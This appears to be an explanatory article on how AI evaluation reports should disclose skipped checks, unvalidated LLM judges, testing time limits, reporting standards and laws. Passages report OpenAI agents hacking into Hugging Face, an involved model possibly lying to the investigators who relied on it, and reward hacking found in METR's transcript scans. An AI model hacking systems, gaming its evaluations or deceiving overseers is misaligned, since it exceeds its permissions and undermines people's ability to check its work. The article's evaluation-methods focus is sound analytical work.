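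Experts can also disagree because the rubric allows two answers, and asking for a single verdict hides this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines an alternative in which people select every verdict they consider reasonable.

Suppose the specialists in the invented report did this and found 92 outputs clearly correct, 92 clearly incorrect and 16 that could go either way. The true score on the sample would then be between 46% and 54%, depending on how one reads the rubric. A clearer rubric might narrow that range, but more labels would not. In the meantime, the report can give the range and the specialists' individual and final verdicts. It can also count the judge's errors separately on the outputs the specialists agreed about, where a wrong verdict is hardest to excuse.

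### Whether an unvalidated judge should earn full credit

Under one criterion in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a report earns half a point if it states whether the evaluators compared the judge with people, with another automated grader or with nothing, and describes any human experts. To earn the full point, it must also give a suitable agreement statistic and state whether the comparison covered all the outputs or a subset. If nobody validated the judge, the report can still earn the full point by briefly explaining why.

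The rule fits STREAM's purpose, which is to grade how evaluations are reported rather than their quality. A reader who learns that nobody checked the judge, and why, knows how much weight to give the score. A rule that rewarded only validation would encourage teams to run a token comparison, or to describe a glance at a few outputs as validation. Teams can also have good reasons to skip validation. Few people are qualified to grade answers about dangerous pathogens, and some of them may not have permission to see the material.

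Oddly, though, the rule gives half a point to a team that compares its judge with three experts but leaves out the agreement statistic, and a full point to a team that makes no comparison and gives the launch date as the reason. Anyone who adds up the points could easily mistake the total for a measure of rigour. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is stricter. It advises evaluators to check the judge against people and makes no exception for those who explain why they didn't.

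The two documents are compatible, since one covers what evaluators should do and the other what they should disclose. STREAM's rule would still be better if it required the explanation to say how the conclusion is affected. Fiedler's checklist similarly requires weakening the claim when there are signs that the judge is unreliable.

STREAM also requires little detail about validations that were done. In its sample text, three experts grade a random 10% of responses, and the report gives a rank correlation with the judge of about 0.8. That earns full credit, but the correlation would be the same if the judge had scored every response one point too high. A report could give the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts' in one more sentence.

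Under STREAM's rule, the invented report could earn the full point by stating that nobody validated Larch 3 because the specialists were unavailable before the launch. Its results would still support only the claim that Larch 3 passed 60% of the outputs.

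## Declaring steps that were skipped or left unfinished

Evaluators who don't have time to validate the judge before a launch may also not have time to run every task, test the final version of the model or read the transcripts. These omissions affect the result differently. If evaluators name what they skipped and estimate how much it could affect the result, readers can usually take it into account.

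### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave to safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the cut as going from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups.

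Evaluators have since published their own dates. In November 2025 METR published a log of its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received an early version on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected this version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR states that it collected the published results after the bug warning, except where it mentions an early version.

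Some testers had even less time in 2026. The nonprofit SecureBio stated at the top of its report that it had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and pointed out that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

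Longer arrangements began in late 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version shortly before release misses problems that arise earlier in development. In November OpenAI agreed to let a six-person Apollo team work inside the company for four months, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can still withhold some information from Apollo and will choose which employees Apollo can interview.

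An outside team may therefore have anything from four working days to four months, and readers can't guess which from the score.

### What evaluators have admitted

Some of the frankest disclosures come from an incident investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at the company investigating the hack. According to Mother Jones, they wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" because there was so much material.

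The researchers relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They hadn't noticed Sol lying to them, but added, "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026). The rogue agents' reasoning had often swayed it. This is more useful than a general warning about AI errors because readers know to be most careful with findings that depend on the agents' accounts of themselves.

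METR also lists recent models it has not yet measured on its page of time-horizon estimates, citing "limited capacity". In May 2026 these included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The list stops readers from assuming that the highest estimate on the chart belongs to the most capable model.

In January 2026, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR that "we did the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result". Building tasks and paying people to attempt them was very expensive. The author still considers the data good enough for the paper's main purpose, estimating how fast time horizons were growing. Estimates for a single model are much less precise, with error bars that have typically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. A disclosure has to mention the claim a shortcut affects, because a shortcut that is harmless for one claim can be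 serious for another.

### How seven common shortcuts affect a result

If evaluators run a random subset of the tasks, the score is less precise but isn't biased. Suppose the team in the invented report had run a random 100 of its 400 tasks and the judge had passed 60. The raw score on all 400 would then be 60%, give or take about eight points. If the team had instead run the 100 shortest tasks and the judge had passed 60, the raw score on all 400 could be anywhere from 15% to 90%, because the model might fail or pass all the others. Readers need to know how many tasks were run, how many were available and how the subset was selected. METR disclosed that it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 90 of the 189 tasks in one of its collections.

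Suppose the invented report ran each task once, and its model would always pass 200 of the tasks, always fail 120, and pass the other 80 half the time. Its expected score is 60%, and a second run would usually come within about three points of the first. Real models can be inconsistent in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

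A single run is often enough to estimate an average over hundreds of tasks, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can ever do something dangerous. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, a single attempt will miss this ability 80% of the time, while ten attempts will miss it 11% of the time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks for the number of runs and recommends reporting the best score as well as the mean in most cases. In its sample text, an invented model averages 47.3% but scores 68.8% in its best run.

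If evaluators test an earlier version of the model than the one released, scores for ability will probably be too low, because developers usually keep improving a model until they release it. Scores for harmful behaviour may be too high if the developer adds safeguards later. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous biological content. This version refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's figure included its filters, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how the released model would behave. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the tested version as a "representative launch candidate". Evaluators can support a label like this by running the released version on a small set of the same tasks and publishing both scores.

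**Limited elicitation.** Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's ability. It includes improving the prompts and choosing the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Too little elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's scaffold, and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. METR called the comparison preliminary because it couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt, and included a curve showing that results improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Readers need this kind of curve because it shows that a bigger budget would probably have made little difference.

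Too little testing can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. Three experts at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in total talking to GPT-5.5, but did not systematically try to get around its safeguards. SecureBio disclosed this and said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

**Skipping transcript review** can make a score too high or too low. METR had GPT-5 scan 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for reward hacking. GPT-5 flagged 27, and people confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5 had caught 95% of known examples from other models, so if it did as well here, it missed about one.

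METR also read many failed runs by an early version of the model and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Removing them raised the model's estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the models hardly changed. METR warned that this correction is biased because it examined only failed runs.

Skipping the human baseline doesn't change a model's score, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether 60% is better or worse than a specialist would do. It can change a time horizon, though. According to the January 2026 post for METR, most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times. If people actually need half the estimated time for every task, the time horizon is twice as long as it should be.

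A very small baseline can mislead too. On one of SecureBio's biology tests, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio reported that number, so readers can tell that the exception means little.

If there is no baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to explain why, ideally with details such as a rough cost, and to offer another comparison. For example, a panel of experts could say which scores would worry them. Evaluators can also compare a model with more capable ones, but *STREAM* warns that this can hide a gradual rise in risk as every new model looks only slightly better than the last.

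If nobody has validated the judge, its errors could make the score too high or too low, but the report can still give readers a range. Suppose we can reasonably assume that the judge passes 85–95% of correct outputs and fails 70–95% of incorrect ones. A raw score of 60% then corresponds to a true score between 46% and 69%. The range is wide because the assumptions are loose, and it depends on the judge actually being within those limits.

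### What 30 clean transcripts show

Evaluators short of time often check a small sample. Suppose someone reads 30 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no errors. It is tempting to conclude that errors are very rare, but if 9.5% of all transcripts contained an error, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing 30 clean ones:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

The check therefore rules out error rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean transcripts, gives almost the same limit (3/30, or 10%). To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 clean transcripts. One error in 30 transcripts would raise the limit to about 15%.

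In the invented report, 9.5% of 400 transcripts is 38. If all 38 were false passes, the score would fall from 60% to 50.5%. The team could have learned more about false passes by choosing its 30 transcripts from the 240 outputs the judge passed. The limit would then be about 23 false passes, so the score could fall only to about 54%.

This reasoning assumes that the sample is random and that the reader notices every error. If the reader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 19%.

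"We reviewed a sample of transcripts and found no issues" therefore leaves out most of what readers need. A better version is "One engineer read 30 transcripts, chosen at random from the 240 passes, and found no cheating or grading errors." It is only slightly longer, and it gives readers the numbers to do the calculation themselves.

### What to state about each shortcut

An entry for a shortcut has five parts: what the claim required, what the team did instead, why they took the shortcut, how it probably affects the result, and whether and when the team will finish the work. The table gives an example entry, with invented details, for each of the seven shortcuts.

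| Shortcut | What the claim called for | What the team did | Why | Likely effect | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of tasks | All 400 tasks | Ran a random 100 | Not enough computing time | Up to about 8 points too high or too low | The other 300 by June 30 |
| One run per task | Six runs | One run | Not enough computing time | About 2 points either way; misses rare successes | Five more runs by June 30 |
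| Earlier version | The released model | Tested a version from May 20 | The final version arrived two days before launch | Probably too low; the released model scored 3 points higher on 100 of the tasks | Full repeat by July 15 |
| Little elicitation | The best score the model can reach | Spent 12 hours on one basic set-up | Five-day testing window | Too low; a better set-up added 6 points for the previous model | No further work planned |
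| No transcript review | People read a random sample | Nobody read any | Reviewers were busy with another launch | Too high if the model cheated, too low if tasks were broken; size unknown | 100 transcripts by June 30 |
| No human baseline | Specialists attempt the same tasks | None did | It would take about 400 hours | None on the score, but no basis for comparing the model with people | 40 tasks by September 30 |
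| Unvalidated judge | Specialists grade a random sample | Nobody compared the verdicts | Specialists unavailable before launch | True score from 46% to 69% on stated assumptions | 200 outputs by July 31 |

The reason for a shortcut can reveal a bias that the rest of the disclosure doesn't. A team that stopped after 100 tasks because its budget ran out has a less precise score, while one that stopped because the first 100 results looked good probably has a score that is too high.

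Estimating the effect of a skipped or unfinished step takes more work than the rest of the disclosure, and evaluators may be tempted to leave it out. They often have some basis for an estimate, such as a small comparison, results from an earlier model or a worst case. If they have none, "size unknown" is acceptable as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on the effect being small.

"No further work planned" is also a good answer, because readers then know the result is final and won't wait for an update.

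### A full disclosure for the invented report

The invented report's one-line result is: "The model scored 60% on 400 open-ended tasks graded by a language model." Suppose the team launched on June 10, 2026, before any specialist had checked the judge, Larch 3. A full disclosure might read:

> **Preliminary result, June 10, 2026.** Larch 3, a language model, marked 60% of the model's outputs correct on 400 open-ended tasks. Nobody has compared its grades with those of specialists. If it passes 85–95% of correct outputs and fails 70–95% of incorrect ones, the true score on these tasks is between 46% and 69%, so we don't yet claim that the model succeeds at most tasks of this kind. We planned to have two specialists grade 200 randomly chosen outputs, but they were unavailable before the launch. They will finish by July 31, and we will claim success at most tasks only if the 95% interval from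 their labels is entirely above 50%. We ran the released version once on every task instead of the planned six times, because we lacked computing time. Repeating the run could move the score by a few points, and we will complete the other five runs by June 30. We planned to read the transcripts of 100 passes but had time for 30, chosen at random. One engineer found no cheating or grading errors in them, but up to 9.5% of passes could still be false (95% confidence), which would lower the score to about 54%. We will read the other 70 by June 30. Because the testing window was five days, we spent only 12 hours adjusting one basic set-up. A better set-up would probably raise the score, but we plan no further work on this. No specialist attempted the tasks, because this would have taken about 400 hours, so we can't tell from the score whether the model is better or worse than a specialist. Specialists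 will attempt 40 of the tasks by September 30. Grading ended on June 4, and three people had three working days to discuss the results before the launch.

The 54% in the transcript entry reflects only problems an engineer could see. The engineer was not a specialist and might have missed wrong answers, so the wider range of 46% to 69% comes first.

The last entry addresses a criterion in *STREAM (ChemBio)* about how long safety teams had to consider the results before the model's release. A report earns half a point for any statement about this and a full point for a rough figure, such as dates or a number of days. STREAM's sample text describes tests that ended on December 23, two weeks of discussion in January and a release on January 25.

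The criterion is useful because a team can run its tests properly and still have too little time to interpret the results. It does not cover how long the testing itself took. But SecureBio promises in its published practices to disclose how long it had access to a model and, if that wasn't enough, how this probably affected its judgment of the risk.

### Placement, "preliminary" labels and corrections

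People copy headline scores into slides, news stories and comparison tables, usually without the surrounding text, so a limitation that could change the conclusion belongs in the same sentence or table cell as the number. The invented result could appear in a table as "60% (judge not validated; plausible range 46–69%)". The cell can link to a section with the remaining details.

METR has set a good example by putting warnings next to the estimates they qualify. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR gave its three estimates and warned in the same paragraph that none of them was robust. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The notice is beside the chart, where anyone looking up an estimate will see it.

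The label "preliminary" is much more informative when the report also states what is missing, when the team will finish it and which result would change the conclusion. Without those details, it could mean that nobody has proofread the report or that nobody has checked the LLM judge. If the planned date passes without an update, the team can replace the label with a statement that it never did the work. Otherwise a result can stay "preliminary" for years while people cite it as final.

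Corrections need a date, the old and new figures, the cause and any change to the conclusion. METR keeps a dated list of updates to its time-horizon page. In the entry for March 3, 2026, METR says it corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its measurements. Readers of an older copy therefore know to check its figures, but the entry does not include the size of the changes. SecureBio promises to publish corrections to its reports when it finds errors or changes its opinion.

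When evaluators correct a score, they can leave the old figure visible next to the new one. If they replace it without saying so, people who cited the earlier score may look as if they copied it wrongly, and readers can't tell how much the result changed. Evaluators also have to correct any summary, chart or press release that repeats the number.

### Whether disclosures change what readers believe

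Few experiments have tested disclosures on readers of AI evaluation reports, but research in other fields offers some evidence.

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues studied how wording affects expert readers. They took 30 cancer trial abstracts that emphasised the treatment's benefits even though the main result was not statistically significant, and rewrote each one without this spin. They then randomly assigned 300 researchers with clinical trial experience to read one abstract, with or without spin, and rate how beneficial the treatment was from 0 to 10.

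The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without it, a difference of 0.7 points (95% interval: 0.1 to 1.4). Readers of the spun abstracts also rated the trials as somewhat less rigorous. They seem to have noticed a problem and still formed a better impression of the treatment.

The summary of an evaluation report serves much the same purpose as an abstract, and its readers are often less expert than those in the trial, so the trial is a good reason to word the summary carefully. It provides less evidence about adding caveats, because the researchers rewrote the misleading text instead of leaving it in place with a warning. A caveat late in a report may do little to correct a confident claim at the start.

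Evaluators may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. The experiments used figures such as unemployment and migration. Participants saw the figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

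People recognised that figures with a range were less certain, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, if at all. Verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. This is a reason to write "46–69%" rather than "results may be subject to some uncertainty".

The result may not carry over fully to skipped steps. People accept that a statistics office can't count every unemployed person, but they may be less forgiving of an evaluation team that could have checked its judge and chose to launch first. The participants were also members of the public, and a regulator or corporate buyer might react differently.

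*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high.

Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the conflict of interest was secret, and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. The estimators allowed for the conflict, but not enough, and their average estimates rose from about $17 to about $18 with disclosure.

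An evaluator could do the same by writing "preliminary" and then claiming more than the results support, reasoning that readers have been warned. But the experiment involved students, small payments and a conflict of interest rather than a skipped check. An evaluator also has a reputation to protect and will probably publish again, which the advisers did not have to consider.

The estimators knew that the advice was biased but had no way to tell by how much, and this difficulty is likely to be more general. Readers who learn only that "the judge was not validated" have the same problem. If the disclosure includes a range, they don't have to work out the adjustment themselves. Dropping the unsupported claim as well makes the report less dependent on the warning.

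### Whether caveats become boilerplate or punish candour

One objection to these disclosures is that evaluators will paste the same paragraph of caveats into every report, and readers will learn to skip it. METR's notes on independence are already nearly identical in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol reports, published seven months apart. In both, METR explains that OpenAI had to approve the post and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The repetition is honest, since the arrangement hadn't changed, but regular readers will probably stop noticing the note.

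Evaluators can put terms that rarely change on a separate page and use the space beside the result for what was different this time. They can decide where a sentence goes by checking whether it could appear unchanged in a report on another model. "LLM judges can make mistakes" could, while "One engineer read 30 of the 240 passes" almost certainly couldn't. It also helps to list first the shortcut that could have affected the result most, because readers who stop early will still see it.

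A harder objection to answer is that disclosure punishes candid evaluators. The Hugging Face investigators volunteered that they had relied on unreliable AI agents, and Mother Jones used the admission against them: "It's not exactly a complete study." A team that had kept quiet would have looked more thorough. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, so they may hesitate to publish how little time a company allowed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

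Readers can reduce the penalty for admitting skipped steps by counting any step a report doesn't mention as a gap. A report that doesn't mention transcript review deserves no more trust than one that admits only 30 transcripts were read, and usually deserves less. Customers and journalists can also ask the team that disclosed less the same questions they ask the team that disclosed more. Many won't, because an admitted weakness is easier to notice than an omission.

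A shared set of questions would help more. AEF-1 includes such a set on testing conditions and conflicts of interest, and the public learned from SecureBio's answers that it had four business days with Astra instead of five. If every evaluator answers the same questions, candid teams no longer look like the only ones with problems, and a blank answer is easy to see. Until more evaluators take part, those who disclose the most will still be at some disadvantage.

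## What standards and laws require, and what they let evaluators withhold

Several organisations list what evaluators should disclose, and following these lists is voluntary. Laws in the European Union, California and New York bind some AI developers, but they deal mainly with severe risks and cover scoring in much less detail than the lists do.

### Where the voluntary texts come from

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most detailed list. Its eight authors included staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and the research group GovAI. One of them, Luca Righetti, had written an earlier checklist, which three of the others separately expanded. The team merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people also scored two published reports with a near-final version so the team could clarify ambiguous wording.

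The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion is worth up to one point, and some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. If the invented report were about biology, 22 criteria would apply, because it used an LLM judge and had no human baseline.

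STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but it says much of its content is likely to suit other subjects, such as cybersecurity. It is labelled version 1, and revisions are planned. That version was still current when Reed and colleagues applied it to three developers' reports in October 2025.

Under STREAM, information counts only if it is in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the original benchmark paper, or for a warning in a separate blog post. This makes reports longer, but readers don't have to look elsewhere for limitations. A team that keeps its standing caveats on another page would need to repeat the important ones briefly in the report.

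CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. On January 30, 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, and took comments until March 31. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft version in its own guidance that July.

NIST has since turned to the related subject of uplift, the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do. In November, it opened comments on another draft with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the comment period runs until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term also used in CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*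 explains.

The other three texts have different purposes. The network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests. ISED's post, part of a series by the network's members, covers evaluation reports in general. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is a developer's proposal for what future standards should contain.

### What they ask evaluators to disclose

| Text | The LLM judge | Its validation | Limitations | Time and resources |
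|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Base model, modifications and grading process | Whether anyone compared it with people or another model, and the agreement or the reason for no comparison | Uncertainty, disagreements and results that would have changed the conclusion | Effort spent drawing out the model's ability, and time to consider the results |
| CAISI's draft | Evaluation details and data | Statistical uncertainty in general | Qualified claims | Cost control when designing the test |
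| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Logs of the judge's work, for the evaluators to keep | A check against people, with no request to publish the result | Uncertainty in the results | No disclosure, but advice on balancing cost and thoroughness |
| ISED | Model version and prompt | How far people audited the automated scores | Confidence intervals, sources of error and conflicts of interest | No request |
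| OpenAI | No specific request | No specific request | Checks for problems such as reward hacking and refusals | The tested model's budget, but not the evaluators' time |

ISED's request for the judge's version and prompt is the simplest to apply because it covers any subject. The final list in OpenAI's playbook has six items: the claim, the content of the test, the tested system, its budget, the methods used to draw out its ability, and checks on whether the result is valid. The checks it names concern problems with the tested model, such as cheating, refusing or having seen the answers. No item mentions LLM judges, so an evaluator could satisfy all six without revealing that a language model did the grading. Elsewhere, the playbook includes the scoring method among the evidence to report when comparing two systems, and it warns about tasks with unfair scoring.

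OpenAI's playbook is mainly about agents and the software around them, which may explain the gap. A seventh item on who or what graded the outputs, and how the grading was checked, would close it.

The network's guidance is the most demanding on validation work itself. It advises checking the judge against people, and doing the same for any model that scans transcripts for cheating. It also recommends keeping the judge's logs as well as the tested model's, so that someone can later see why an answer passed. But the guidance excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so a team could follow it closely, find that its judge was lenient, and still publish the raw score.

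Published outputs would let outsiders find that problem. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes CAISI's three reporting practices: analysing uncertainty, sharing evaluation details and data, and qualifying claims. In the draft, CAISI suggests considering results for individual items as well as averages, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want to make transcripts a precondition for judging an agent's safety.

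They support this with their own work on a customer-service benchmark. A language model read each agent's full transcript, looked for broken rules and quoted the evidence. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a final accuracy score would not have revealed. The letter explains what the model did but doesn't mention whether people checked its findings, which shows how easily a summary can omit a judge's validation.

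All five texts address uncertainty or limitations in some form, but a general request may not cover a judge's errors. ISED calls for a confidence interval in almost every report. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for the choice of questions, and would be the same whether the grader was excellent or poor. ISED covers judge errors separately, in its request about human audits. The invented report could give "60%, plus or minus 5 points" and meet the request for an interval but not the one about audits.

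STREAM requires evaluators to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In STREAM's sample text, an invented developer sent its conditions for a higher risk rating to the British and American government institutes before testing, so readers can see that it did not choose its standard after seeing the score. This criterion would be useful for preliminary results too.

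### The missing question about time

For full credit under STREAM, evaluators who tried to get around a model's safeguards must give some indication of how hard they tried, such as the hours spent. They must also report the limits on the tested model's time or tokens. These criteria don't cover how long the evaluators had for testing and for checking the grading, and neither does the criterion on time to consider the results.

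"Budget" in OpenAI's playbook has a similarly narrow meaning. It includes the model's tokens, attempts, running time and cost. The playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the top of that range. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound. But a report could give all of these budget figures and omit that two people had four days to do the work.

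The network's guidance acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of resources. It says it is an open question which steps they should prioritize and whether less resource-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice. While these questions remain open, evaluators can hardly claim that a shortcut was standard practice, which is another reason to describe it.

One extra criterion in STREAM would cover most of this: "Does the report state how long the evaluators had, and which planned checks they did not finish?" It would fit STREAM's aim of asking only for information that a team already has. It is also concrete, and STREAM uses concrete questions rather than vague ones so that teams can't get credit for empty answers.

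### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

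The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the evidence from the test is sound, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test. Under the appendix, evaluation teams should also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests.

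These are general standards, and an unchecked LLM judge could breach them. If nobody knows how often a judge passes wrong answers, its scores are hard to defend as sound evidence. A team that had to skip the check because of a launch date may also have had too little time. Developers send the Code's full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they publish only a summary, where one is necessary, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A regulator could therefore learn about the missing check while customers did not. The Act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

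California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify how they must score a test or check a grader.

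The law can still apply to a hidden shortcut in two ways. First, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer whose framework promised that experts would check its graders would break the law by skipping that check. Second, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

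Suppose a developer announces that its model can't give meaningful help with biological weapons, based on a low score from an LLM judge. If the judge was too strict, the score may greatly understate the model's knowledge. Whether the announcement broke the law would depend partly on what the developer knew, because the law makes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company whose staff had seen the judge mark many correct answers wrong would struggle to use that exception.

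A company that never checked its LLM judge would have an easier time showing good faith, which creates an awkward incentive not to check. It would still have to show that relying on an unchecked judge was reasonable. That is harder to argue when widely used standards call for validation, so voluntary guidance may have some legal effect.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. It also prohibited knowingly misleading statements and omissions, which would have dealt more directly with a developer's failure to disclose an LLM judge. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

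None of these laws specifically requires a public report to disclose an LLM judge, its validation or a skipped check. They would probably not apply to the invented report if its 400 tasks were ordinary office work, because the result would be unrelated to catastrophic risk.

General consumer law might apply if a company used the 60% to sell the model. In the United States, companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims in advertising, and leaving out important information can be deceptive. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general text. Advertising a success rate from an LLM judge that nobody had checked could raise the same question of whether the company had enough evidence for its claim, though the Workado case didn't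 involve an LLM judge.

### What evaluators have good reason to withhold

Some details could help people do harm. A biology test may contain instructions useful to someone making a weapon, and its model answers are even more dangerous. ISED recommends describing how evaluators built and checked such a test, and giving harmless made-up examples in place of the real questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also allows heavy redaction. Its sample item removes the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the type of task, the length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty relative to the others.

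Methods for getting around a model's safeguards raise the same problem, because a full account would work as a manual. ISED suggests sending them securely to the developer, which can fix the weakness, or to a government institute. The public can still learn which kind of safeguard failed and how much effort it took to get around it.

Evaluators also need to keep even harmless test questions out of later models' training data, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to do the work. Publishing only part of a test can reveal whether a later model has trained on the published part. Suppose the team behind the invented report publishes a random 100 of its tasks and keeps 300 private. If a later model scores 75% on the public tasks and 60% on the private ones, the 15-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about ten points, so the model has probably trained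 on the published tasks.

ISED warns that a small private portion may not be enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. Scale AI took the stricter approach with DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it built with CAISSI. Scale told FedScoop that it held the data back so that no model would have seen the questions.

Claims of trade secrecy are the hardest for outsiders to assess. A developer may not want to reveal an unreleased model or the software it uses to get the best performance from an agent. California's law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

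OpenAI's list is looser because it applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't require evaluators to mention what they left out or show it to anyone else. That exception could cover any of the six items, including the checks on whether the result is valid.

### Whether secrecy can extend to the judge

Evaluators may have reasons to withhold details about an LLM judge, but they rarely have reason to withhold that they used one or whether anyone checked it. A sentence such as "A language model graded the answers, and nobody compared its verdicts with an expert's" contains no dangerous biology, attack methods or test questions.

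| Reason for secrecy | What evaluators might withhold | What they can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Rubrics and model answers | That an LLM judge used them, who checked it and how often they agreed |
| Attack methods | The judge's errors on particular kinds of attack | That people checked the judge, and its overall error rates |
| Test leakage | Most questions and their rubrics | The general grading prompt, and the size and result of the check |
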